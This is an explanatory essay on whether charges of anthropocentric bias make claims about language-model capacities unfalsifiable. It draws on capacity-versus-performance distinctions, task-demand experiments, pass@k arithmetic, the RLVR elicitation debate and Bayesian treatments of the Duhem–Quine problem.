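# Whether charges of anthropocentric bias make capacity claims about language models unfalsifiable

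## What is anthropocentric bias in testing language models, and why might the charge make claims unfalsifiable?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers give the models tests borrowed from psychology, for example of grammar or of reasoning by analogy, and much of their disagreement about the results concerns failure. If a model gets most of the answers wrong, the natural conclusion is that it lacks the ability being tested. Some researchers object that this conclusion often rests on anthropocentric bias, which means judging a system by human standards without justification and so missing a capacity that it has. The test may have contained an obstacle unrelated to the ability, or the model may do the task in a way that people do not.

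Such defences are sometimes right. But anyone can offer one after any failure, and if that is always enough to save the claim that the model has the ability, no observation could count against the claim. Philosophers of science call such a claim unfalsifiable.

### Capacity and performance

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) distinguish performance from competence, a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a given test. Competence, or capacity, is what the system can do under fair testing conditions. They introduce the distinction with two students who take the same exam. One has learned nothing but passes by copying from a neighbour, while the other knows the material but fails because of anxiety. An examiner who went by the marks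 alone would be wrong about both. Fair conditions exclude luck, as when the right answers happen to be very common words that a model would produce anyway. They also exclude anything outside the capacity that impedes it, which makes the definition look circular.

The distinction is a reason for caution about success as well as failure. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that a high score on a syntax test does not establish competence in syntax unless the testers have ruled out shallow shortcuts. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models readily infer a missing capacity from a bad score but refuse to infer a capacity from a good one. They suspect that the motive is a reasonable fear of anthropomorphic bias, which means crediting a system with human qualities without sufficient evidence. They give examples of this one-sided caution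 but no count of published studies, so it is unclear how common it is.

At least one linguist, Roni Katzir, has openly defended blaming a language model's failures on its competence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, quote his view that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". They take his reason to be that a person who stumbles over a difficult sentence can recover with more time, whereas a model's probabilities for the next word follow from its design, its training and the preceding text, so extra time doesn't help it. If that were so, no language model would be like the anxious student, who knows the material but fails the test.

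*Agentic Large Language Models*, a later textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), takes the opposite view, that one failure does not prove a capacity is absent. It gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the question.

### Auxiliary oversight

Millière and Rathkopf divide anthropocentric bias into two kinds. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is overlooking that an auxiliary factor may have caused a failure. An auxiliary factor is something that lowers performance on a test but is not part of the capacity being tested. Testers can make this error by giving people more help than they give models, such as practice rounds and feedback, or by including a step that is trivial for people but hard for a model.

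Language models receive text in chunks called tokens, and "strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". A model asked to count the r's in the word therefore has no direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) likens a miscount to a limit of perception and draws no strong conclusion from it about the model's reasoning.

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three sorts of auxiliary factor. One is task demands, which are jobs a test imposes on top of the one it is meant to measure. To qualify, an obstacle must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. In a dispute over letter-string puzzles, for instance, defenders of the models attributed failures to the counting that the puzzles required.

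Limits on computation at test time restrict how much work a model can do on the task itself, rather than adding another task. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that must answer at once to a student doing sums in her head, and a model that may first write out intermediate steps to a student with pen and paper. They also ran an experimental model, built by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, that can repeat its internal processing any number of times before it answers. The test sentence described someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because something was "too big". After a few repetitions the model gave "jars" the higher probability, but after more repetitions the correct answer, "glow sticks", became more probable. Only the amount of computation had changed. This is a single example, but it bears directly on Katzir's argument, because more computation helped.

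The remaining kind is interference between internal mechanisms. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where nine plus five makes two. The network formed a general procedure for such sums, but answers it had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results on new sums until a later phase of training removed them. Millière and Rathkopf respond to the objection that the network's competence was merely fragile by arguing that researchers can separate the general procedure from the process that disrupts it. Their response depends on having looked inside the network, because a suppressed capacity and an absent one may look the same from the network's answers alone.

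### A task demand measured

The best-documented of these factors is the demand that a question about language places on a model. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) takes the idea from developmental psychology, where researchers have long argued over whether young children fail tests because they lack the ability or because the tests also strain their memory and attention.

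To test grammar, Hu and Frank used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one form of the test, they asked the model, "Which of the following two sentences is more grammatically correct in English?" The model was to answer 1 or 2, and they presented each pair in both orders. In the other form, they asked no question. They computed the probability that the model assigned to each sentence and counted a success when the grammatical one was more probable. (Millière and Rathkopf describe this experiment with a slightly different question, which comes from the earlier study by Hu and Levy.) Comparing probabilities requires only that the model know the grammar, while answering the question also requires it to interpret the question and turn what it knows into a choice between two numerals.

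Hu and Frank did the same for three further abilities, each in a lighter and a heavier form. They tested 13 openly available models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They predicted that models would do worse on the heavier form, and that this gap would shrink as models grew.

| Ability | Lighter form | Heavier form | Did the gap shrink with size? |
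|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is more correct | Yes (p = 0.046) |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Read off the probability of the right word | Ask which word comes next, then read off its probability | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Analogies between rows of digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Have the model write the answer | Yes (p = 0.009) |
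| Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | Have the model write the answer | No significant effect |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if model size had no effect on the gap. For three of the abilities, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds. If a model answers correctly with frequency p, its log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50 per cent and about 2.2 at 90 per cent. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 80 per cent on the lighter form and 60 per cent on the heavier one has a gap of 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98. For word prediction, they subtracted one log probability from the other.

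The lighter forms of the two language tests generally gave the better results. On grammar, the Pythia and OLMo models scored close to chance when Hu and Frank asked them directly, so a researcher who had used only that method might have concluded that they could not tell good sentences from bad. The pattern had exceptions. In the Pythia family, the gap between the two forms hardly changed with size, and on the trick questions larger models did no better than small ones because they strongly favoured the tempting answer. Hu and Frank also tested one OLMo model on analogies and word prediction at ten stages of its training, and the lighter form revealed both abilities earlier.

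Hu and Frank ran the tests in March 2024 on small models that had learned to continue text but had no further training to follow instructions, and they tried only one wording of each question. Their result doesn't excuse a failure by a much larger model today. If anything, the excuse is weaker for larger models, because the gap shrinks with size.

Hu and Frank's explanation was falsifiable. If small models simply lacked the abilities, they might have done equally badly on both forms, and the predicted gap would not have appeared. But Hu and Frank concede that their notion of a task demand is informal. They judged demands to be low where a test resembled the model's training or narrowed the range of answers. No agreed list of demands exists, and someone who wants to defend a model can usually think of another.

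### Mechanistic chauvinism

Millière and Rathkopf's other kind of bias, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, concerns models that pass a test. It means denying that a model has a capacity because it works differently from humans. Suppose a model learns a general method for adding numbers that is unlike anything people do. In their view, this difference is no reason to deny that the model can add. They would judge the method by whether it is robust and carries over to new cases.

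Their real example is syntax. Many linguists in Chomsky's tradition hold that language models lack genuine syntactic competence, however well they judge whether sentences are grammatical, because they are statistical systems trained to predict words. Millière and Rathkopf point to growing evidence that the models represent hierarchical sentence structure internally, even if their computations differ from those that linguistic theory describes. They argue that equating competence with the architecture that linguists attribute to people settles the question by definition.

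### The objection

Both halves of this account protect capacity claims from bad inferences, but they may also let defenders of those claims dismiss any evidence against them.

1. A model fails a test of some capacity.
2. For every such failure, there is some auxiliary factor that could have caused it.
3. A defender may therefore put the failure down to an auxiliary factor, without first showing that the factor was at work.
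4. If a new test removes that factor and the model fails again, steps 2 and 3 apply to the new failure as well.
5. So no failure, and no series of failures, counts against the capacity.
6. Failures are the only behaviour that could count against it.
7. So nothing the model does could count against the claim that it has the capacity.

A parallel argument deals with differences from humans.

1. A model passes tests of a capacity, and researchers find that it does so by a process unlike the human one.
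2. A difference from humans is not in itself a reason to deny the capacity.
3. A defender may therefore treat any such process as a legitimate non-human way of having the capacity, without saying which processes would not qualify.
4. So no discovery about how the model works counts against the capacity.

The error in each argument is at step 3. Some obstacle could have caused a failure, but it does not follow that one did. Grzankowski and colleagues, who are sympathetic to ascribing mental capacities to models, set a stricter condition. They hold that one may keep attributing a capacity after a failure only if there is a plausible explanation of the failure that is better than the capacity's absence. The miscounted r's in "strawberry" meet this condition fairly well, since anyone can check how a model divides up the word without knowing whether it counted correctly. An unnamed obstacle does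 not meet it. Likewise, a process that differs from the human one may still be the wrong sort, such as rote recall.

Together, the two arguments make a capacity claim harder to falsify than either does alone. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside a model to find out whether it failed because it lacks a mechanism or because the mechanism was suppressed. But this inspection can't settle the question for a defender who also accepts the argument about differences, because the defender can interpret whatever researchers find as an unfamiliar form of the capacity.

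Millière and Rathkopf do not themselves argue this way. They insist that whether a model has a given capacity is an empirical question. They do not discuss the objection, but they devote a section to a different one, that human cognition is the only sensible yardstick for systems that learn from human writing. They answer that human cognition is a good place to start a search but not a condition that every mind must meet.

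Others have made charges of untestability on different grounds. Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that some denials of machine intelligence are unfalsifiable. Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that claims of reasoning in language models are not refutable because the training data and the transcripts are closed to inspection.

### From "always" to "persistent possibility"

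The account's wording has changed, which affects how strongly it invites the objection. A 2024 preprint by Millière and Rathkopf describes auxiliary oversight as the tendency to assume that failures on a test of a capacity "always indicate" that the capacity is missing. The article published under the same title in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026 describes it as the tendency to overlook "the persistent possibility" that something else caused the failures.

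The change alters the logic of the claim. In the preprint, Millière and Rathkopf reject the generalisation that whenever a model fails, the capacity is missing. One anxious student is enough to refute that generalisation, and someone who gives it up can still hold that most failures are good evidence of a missing capacity. In the published article, they assert that whenever a model fails, the capacity may still be there. That possibility remains even after a tester has removed three obstacles, and the definition gives no indication of how likely it is or when she may set it aside. This is almost exactly step 2 of the argument about failures.

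The preprint contains two other passages that would have helped against the objection but are not in the article. In one, Millière and Rathkopf conclude that successes and failures both provide "defeasible evidence" about competence, meaning evidence that counts unless further information overrides it. In the other, they say that a model that adds by looking up sums in a giant memorised table would not be competent at addition, because it could not deal with new cases. That gives the argument about differences a clear counterexample.

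Few researchers believe that failure always shows a missing capacity, so hardly anyone was guilty of the bias under the old definition. The new wording avoids that problem, and it can also be read more mildly. To overlook a possibility is to fail to consider it, so a tester who considers the likely obstacles, checks for them and finds none has overlooked nothing. On that reading, "persistent" means only that the question comes up again with each new test. The milder reading fits the rest of the article better, but someone who reads only the definition could easily take the stronger one.

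### What is supposed to be unfalsifiable

The word "unfalsifiable" could apply to three different things in this debate, and a point against one of them may leave the others standing.

The capacity claim is about what a model can do, such as tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and Frank's comparison of probabilities could have counted against that claim if the models had given the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability about half the time.

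Millière and Rathkopf call a pattern of reasoning biased when it lacks adequate justification, so a charge of auxiliary oversight can be correct even if the model does lack the capacity. For example, a tester who never checked whether the model could follow the answer format has drawn an unsupported conclusion, even if it is true. The tester can refute the charge by showing that they made the checks.

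People may also keep defending the claim each time a model fails a test, and the argument about failures describes this habit. The argument needs step 4, the repetition, because a single appeal to an auxiliary factor is an ordinary hypothesis that someone can investigate. One stubborn defender does not make a capacity claim untestable, since other researchers can still say what result would make them give it up. The claim itself would be untestable only if the problem were in its content, for example if it defined the capacity so that no failure could contradict it.

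## Is a capacity defined so that no failure could count against it?

Millière and Rathkopf define a capacity as what a system can do under fair conditions. This definition allows for failure, because a system with no mechanism for adding numbers will fail at addition even when nothing impedes it. The difficulty is in deciding whether a particular test was fair.

### Judging fairness by the result

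Suppose a model fails an addition test, and the only evidence that something impeded it is the failure itself. A defender who accepts that evidence will call every failed test unfair and every passed test fair. The claim that the model can add then means only that it passes the tests it passes, which is true of any system. The same reasoning would imply that a pocket calculator can translate Finnish, since the defender would call every translation test it failed unfair.

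To avoid circular reasoning, testers need a way to tell whether conditions are fair without looking at the disputed score. Millière and Rathkopf's requirement that an obstacle be conceptually independent of the capacity helps, because anyone can check it before the test. For instance, knowing that "had bought that chairs" is ungrammatical doesn't require answering with a numeral. Their other requirement, that the obstacle lower performance, calls for a comparison, such as Hu and Frank's test of the same sentences with and without the obstacle. A tester can also look for the obstacle's effect on a different task. If a model reliably answers 1 or 2 when asked which of two numbers is larger, the answer format is a poor explanation for its failure on grammar.

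Millière and Rathkopf offer a further criterion for deciding when a task that is trivial for people is a real demand on a model. They ask whether a failure comes from the parts of the model that explain its successes or from other parts. This criterion works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there are no successes to explain.

### Packed glass

Philosophers have met the same difficulty with dispositions such as fragility. A fragile glass cannot be defined simply as one that would break if dropped, because a glass packed in thick foam survives the fall and is still fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the fragility. Adding "unless something prevents it" to the definition allows for the foam, but it also makes a block of granite fragile if whatever holds the granite together counts as preventing the break.

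In practice this troubles nobody, because we can identify packing without waiting to see whether the glass breaks. Packing is soft material that absorbs an impact, it protects eggs as well as glasses, and we can take it off. If someone unwraps the glass and it survives ten drops onto a stone floor, it is not fragile, and nobody would be convinced by the claim that some undetectable packing must remain.

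In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply the idea to language models. They count as the model only the core function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They treat everything around it as background conditions, including the program that cuts text into tokens, the rule for choosing a token from the scores, the wording of the prompt, and any filter on the output. If a company puts a perfect filter on a model that can write hate speech, then in their view the filter masks the model's general ability without removing it, though the model and filter together lack that ability. They compare this to someone who can break vases in general but cannot break one that is in bubble wrap. They admit that their boundary between model and conditions is largely a convention, but researchers can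 fix it before a test.

The comparison with a packed glass suits obstacles outside a model better than obstacles inside it. Toughening a glass by heat treatment makes it less fragile, while packing only protects a glass that is still fragile. So when one process inside a network spoils the output of another, researchers have to show that the two are separable before calling the first a mask. Retraining raises a similar problem. Harding and Sharadin regard a retrained model as a new model, although they accept that if an ability appears after very little retraining, this is indirect evidence that the old model had it.

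### What would count as failing

Harding and Sharadin begin with a simpler analysis, which they think most people who build and test models take for granted. On this analysis, a model can do something if it does it reliably under some background conditions. They object that reliable success can be a coincidence. A user might tell a model, "Whatever I ask, output 57", and then ask for 23 + 34. The model would give the right answer without doing any addition.

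They therefore borrow a condition from the philosophy of human ability, where a traditional view holds that a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. Roughly, a model has an ability if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. Saying that a model tries does not imply that it has a will. A model tries to add if adding is the best explanation of its output, whether or not the answer is right. An evaluator can test this by changing the input and checking that the answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does, for example from "+" to "plus". The model that must output 57 fails this test, since it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34.

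Harding and Sharadin turn the analysis into a procedure:

1. Decide what counts as success and write many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts.
3. Put every question to the model under each set.
4. Discard the answers on which the model was not trying, using a test registered in advance.
5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions, conclude that it has the ability. If there is no such set, conclude that it lacks it.

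Step 5 allows failures to count against a capacity. For example, a model might always give an answer that is one too high, such as 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, even when the evaluator rewords the questions. It would pass the test for trying but get every sum wrong. If it did so under all conditions, the evaluator would conclude that it cannot add.

A defender might reply that the model was trying to add and then add one, so step 4 should remove its answers. Almost any consistent error can be redescribed as success at a different task, so it matters that the evaluator registers the test for trying beforehand. Discarding answers also causes trouble when a model merely guesses, because its answers change with the wording and step 4 removes most of them. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any ability that a model tries to exercise on only a narrow range of questions. They also admit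 that a model that never tried would be a problem for their analysis, because it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. To fix this, they suggest requiring that some route to success be practically available, meaning that the model is reasonably likely to take it.

### "Some prompt would bring it out"

There is a gap between steps 2 and 5. The evaluator tries several sets of conditions, but the model lacks the ability only if no set would bring it out. One genuine success can verify the claim that some prompt would bring an ability out, but no feasible number of failures can refute it, since the next prompt might work. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different 100-token prompts, which is far too many to test.

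The claim becomes refutable once someone limits the search. For example, testing 200 prompts could refute the claim that one of them will raise the score above 80 per cent. One natural limit, which Harding and Sharadin suggest, is the setting where people will use the model. Users of a chatbot on a website can usually change only the prompt, so evaluators who want to know what it can do there need to vary only the prompt.

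Li and Liu (2026) propose a more general bound in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce under finite budgets for things such as sampling and search. They consider bare possibility much too weak a standard, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to a great many strings of tokens. They concede that accessible support varies with the budget and that there is no single way to measure it. A defender can therefore always ask for a bigger budget, but she is then making a new claim, and the original claim is still refuted.

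### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

The number of attempts is an easy bound to overlook. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of being right at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers call this probability, averaged over a set of questions, pass@k. A guesser who picks at random among 1,000 possible answers has a p of 0.001.

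| Attempts (k) | Probability of at least one correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 |
| 5,000 | 0.993 |

Given 5,000 attempts at each of 100 questions, the guesser would on average solve 99 of them. The example is realistic, since researchers often test models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. For any p above zero, the formula approaches 1 as k grows, so with unlimited attempts a model counts as able to do anything that is not strictly impossible for it.

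*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose correct answers took only 30 different values. A model without special training in reasoning solved every problem within 8,192 attempts. A guesser who knew the 30 values would solve about 97 per cent of the problems within 100 attempts.

As a remedy, Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. If τ is 0.2, the guesser's expected success rate is far below the threshold, and extra attempts do not help. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1,000, more than 99.99 per cent of the weight falls on thresholds below 1 per cent, so pass@1000 is almost useless for finding out whether a model is right more often than once in a hundred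 attempts. The appropriate threshold depends on the ability. Harding and Sharadin point out that a single instance of hate speech may be cause for concern.

### Was the reasoning there before the training?

This arithmetic matters to a dispute that began in 2025 over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model produces many answers to math or programming problems, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The dispute is about whether this gives the model new reasoning ability or only brings out what the earlier "base" model could already do.

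Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 per cent ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models were already capable of the reasoning the trained models showed.

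Guessing is an obvious threat to this conclusion, and Yue and colleagues took precautions against it. They acknowledged that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, and they relied on results at 128 or 1,024 attempts. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the checks by luck. They also read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 questions that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. On AIME 2024 the figure was five out of six, leaving out one unclear case, and blind guessing does not produce sound reasoning at such rates.

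Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counting a success only when both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The advantage was less apparent on two other benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues used a small language model to grade the reasoning because there was too much for people to read. They repeated each check and inspected some of the hardest cases themselves, but the grader makes mistakes. Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand, which is more reliable for each solution, but they covered only a few dozen questions, so neither check is conclusive.

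Part of the disagreement is about how reliable a model must be before it counts as having the ability. Dragoi and colleagues tested models on five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from those in training. The starting model got 15 per cent of the problems right in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1 per cent right in at least four fifths. The best trained model scored 34 and 23 per cent. Someone who requires only occasional success can say that the starting model already had a fair part of the ability, while someone who requires consistency will say that it had almost none.

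*KARL* (2026), a study of models that search for information over many steps, states that if training only sharpens abilities the model already has, the best result from many attempts should hardly change. If training teaches something new, the model should solve problems that it previously could not solve with any number of attempts. The trained model's best of two attempts beat the untrained model's best of sixteen. This is good evidence about sixteen attempts, but it doesn't show what the untrained model would have done with a thousand.

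Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a model from scratch on artificial rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew all its training data and could check every step it took. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts, because it had learned to merge several permitted steps into one.

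But these problems were hard because the ordinary step-by-step solution was too long for the 256 tokens the model was allowed. A defender of the base model could call that limit an auxiliary factor and say that the model could apply the rules but ran out of tokens. This defense works if the capacity in question is applying the rules, because the limit is then like packing. But if the capacity is finding valid shortcuts, the limit is a legitimate part of the test, and the base model did not show that capacity in 1,024 attempts.

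Other recent results support the view that ordinary reinforcement learning adds little. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped models chain several small problems together only if their earlier training had included some shorter chains. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that this training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. When they also supplied a few worked solutions near the limit of what each model could do, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) reports that the training changes which outputs a model tends to produce but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. Once researchers fix the number of attempts, they can therefore test the claim that a base model could already do something.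 That claim has held up in some experiments and failed in others.

### Would more time change a model's grammar?

To say that circumstances mask a model's capacity is to assume that the model has that capacity. Roni Katzir denies this for grammar, and he and his co-authors have restated the argument in a narrower form. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) start from the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". English grammar permits it, but people struggle with it, usually because, on the standard explanation, they run short of working memory. This explains why such sentences seem hard while "John ate apple the" seems wrong, and why each further level of nesting makes them harder. Ziv and colleagues see no comparable split between grammar and working memory in current language models. They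 find "no reason to think" that more or less time and memory would change how a model handles nested clauses or subject-verb agreement.

If they are right, defenders cannot excuse a model's failures on such sentences by citing limited time or memory, so claims about its grammatical capacity are easier to falsify than claims about a person's.

Outside grammar, there is good evidence that more computation changes what models do. Millière and Rathkopf cite Geiping and colleagues, whose experimental model scored higher on reasoning benchmarks when it repeated its internal processing more often. They also cite Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who improved a model's results on difficult mathematics and science by letting it write more before answering. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this, since William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that models of the standard design cannot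 solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and that writing out intermediate steps extends what they can compute. Extra computation changes the probabilities of a model's answers, whereas repeated sampling only draws again from the same probabilities and so would help a guesser too.

None of this evidence concerns grammar. In Millière and Rathkopf's demonstration, the model had to decide whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big. Both nouns are plural and either answer makes a grammatical sentence, so the extra computation improved the model's common sense and is not evidence against Ziv and colleagues' claim. A study by Andrew Lampinen, which Millière and Rathkopf also describe, is more relevant. With a few examples in the prompt, language models did as well as people or better on verb agreement in nested clauses, so how a model handles these sentences depends on how it is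 tested. But examples are not extra time or memory, and Katzir already accepts that a model's probabilities depend on the preceding text.

A direct test would vary the number of repetitions in a model like Geiping's and measure how strongly the model prefers the correct verb after one, two or three nested clauses. If the preference grew with repetition, and deeper nesting needed more repetitions, the model would show much the same pattern that led linguists to separate memory from grammar in people. If repetition made no difference, Ziv and colleagues would be right about that model.

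Even a positive result would not answer Ziv and colleagues' other objection, that correctness differs from likelihood. A sentence can be likely but incorrect, like "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", or correct but unlikely, like the sentence about the mouse. A language model provides only likelihoods, and more computation just changes them. Ziv and colleagues allow that research on the inner workings of models may eventually uncover a separate notion of correctness.

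How much this objection matters depends on what competence means. Ziv and colleagues mean an internal grammar that distinguishes correct sentences from incorrect ones. Millière and Rathkopf worded their definition partly to avoid assuming that a model has human-like knowledge. A model could meet their definition by reliably giving the correct verb the higher probability, without any separate notion of correctness. The same finding could therefore count against competence in Ziv and colleagues' sense but not against the capacity to choose the right verb, so testers need to say beforehand which one they are testing.

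## How much should a failure count when the test itself may be at fault?

Even if testers say which capacity they mean and limit the number of attempts, a failure may still mislead them because the test may have been unfair. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem, which applies to telescopes as much as to language models.

### The Duhem–Quine problem

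Duhem pointed out that a physicist never tests a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction, she also needs assumptions about her instruments and anything else that might affect the result. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) quotes Duhem's conclusion that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to all beliefs, even those of mathematics and logic.

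The psychologist Paul Meehl listed the members of the group in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990). He gave a test the form (T + At + Ai + Cp + Cn) → (O1 → O2), which for a test of grammar could mean the following.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| T | The theory | The model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones |
| At | Supporting theories | A model with this ability will use it when asked which sentence is correct |
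| Ai | Assumptions about instruments | The answer key and the scoring program are right |
| Cp | Other things are equal | Nothing else pushes the model towards the wrong answer |
| Cn | Experimental conditions | The tester ran the test as described |

If all five hold, then whenever the tester presents a pair of sentences (O1), the model chooses the grammatical one (O2). If it chooses the ungrammatical one, it follows only that at least one of the five is false.

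In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) finds the same problem in benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models. People who reason well also tend to have good working memory. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, one of the benchmarks may be faulty, or the theory linking the two abilities may not apply to language models. Freiesleben would often doubt the benchmarks first, because researchers have only begun to develop rigorous ways to validate them.

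Defenders of a capacity are therefore right that a failure never proves its absence. But the same is true of every scientific claim, so this alone doesn't make capacity claims worse than others. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Le Verrier later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity accounts for the irregularity without it. The two explanations had the same logical form, so researchers need something besides logic to decide how far to trust such an explanation.

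### One failure, then three

Probability gives part of the answer. Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 0.5 that a model has a capacity (whether that is the right starting point is a question about the burden of proof) and a probability of 0.5 that the test is unfair. A model with the capacity passes a fair test with probability 0.95 and an unfair one with probability 0.1. A model without it passes either kind with probability 0.1, by luck.

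The model fails the test. A model with the capacity would have failed with probability 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.475, and a model without it with probability 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, the odds that the model has the capacity fall from 1 to 0.475 / 0.9, or about 0.53. The probability therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.35.

A defender says that the answer format confused the model. The figure of 0.35 already includes an even chance that this excuse is available. The tester changes the format, the model fails again, and the defender blames unusual words in the sentences. After a third failure, she blames the sentences' length. If each new factor is independent of the others and again has a probability of 0.5, every failure multiplies the odds by 0.53. Confidence in the capacity drops to about 0.22 after the second failure and 0.13 after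 the third. The three failures together count against the capacity even though the defender had a reasonable excuse for each, contrary to the argument that no series of failures could.

A better second test would have saved time. If the researcher knows the second test is fair and the model fails it too, the probability that the model has the capacity falls to about 0.03. It would take six failures on doubtful tests to bring her confidence that low.

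Gershman, a psychologist, uses a simpler formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens. If h is the prior probability of the main hypothesis and a is the probability of the auxiliary assumption, here that the test is fair, then after a failed prediction

new probability of the main hypothesis = h × (1 − a) / (1 − ah).

The formula treats failure as impossible if the model has the capacity and the test is fair, and as certain otherwise. With h and a both at 0.5, the probability that the model has the capacity falls to 0.33 after a failure, close to the 0.35 above. With h at 0.9 and a unchanged, it falls only to 0.82. Someone who began very confident in a capacity may therefore keep most of that confidence after one failure, and Gershman stresses that this need not reflect motivated reasoning. But every failure lowers the probability unless the test was certain to be unfair (a = 0).

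### What happens to the passes

Doubts about a test also affect how much a pass should count. The next table gives the researcher's confidence after a single result, starting from 0.5 each time.

| Chance that the test is unfair | After a failure | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row does not depend on the particular numbers. A failure is no evidence against a capacity only if models with and without it are equally likely to fail. They are then equally likely to pass, so a pass is no evidence for the capacity either. A defender who discounts all failures on a test therefore cannot cite successes on it as evidence of the capacity.

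She may reply that success on an obstructed test is especially impressive, and she is partly right. Suppose a test is so badly obstructed that a model with the capacity passes only 20 per cent of the time, while a model without it passes once in a thousand attempts. If we start with 0.5 confidence that a model has the capacity, one pass would raise that to above 0.99, while one failure would lower it only to 0.44. Ten independent failures without a pass, however, would still lower it to about 0.10.

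A researcher who follows Freiesleben's advice to doubt the benchmark first should likewise trust both good and bad scores less. Freiesleben also recommends a check that doesn't rely on the disputed score. If two teams independently build benchmarks for the same task, models that do well on one should do well on the other. If they don't, at least one benchmark is suspect.

### Would the failure have surprised anyone?

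*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) describes a case in which a failed prediction rightly counted for almost nothing against a theory. Astronomers had observed that the Moon seemed to be slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and scientists took his result as a triumph for the theory. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, which meant the observation conflicted with the theory. Astronomers treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

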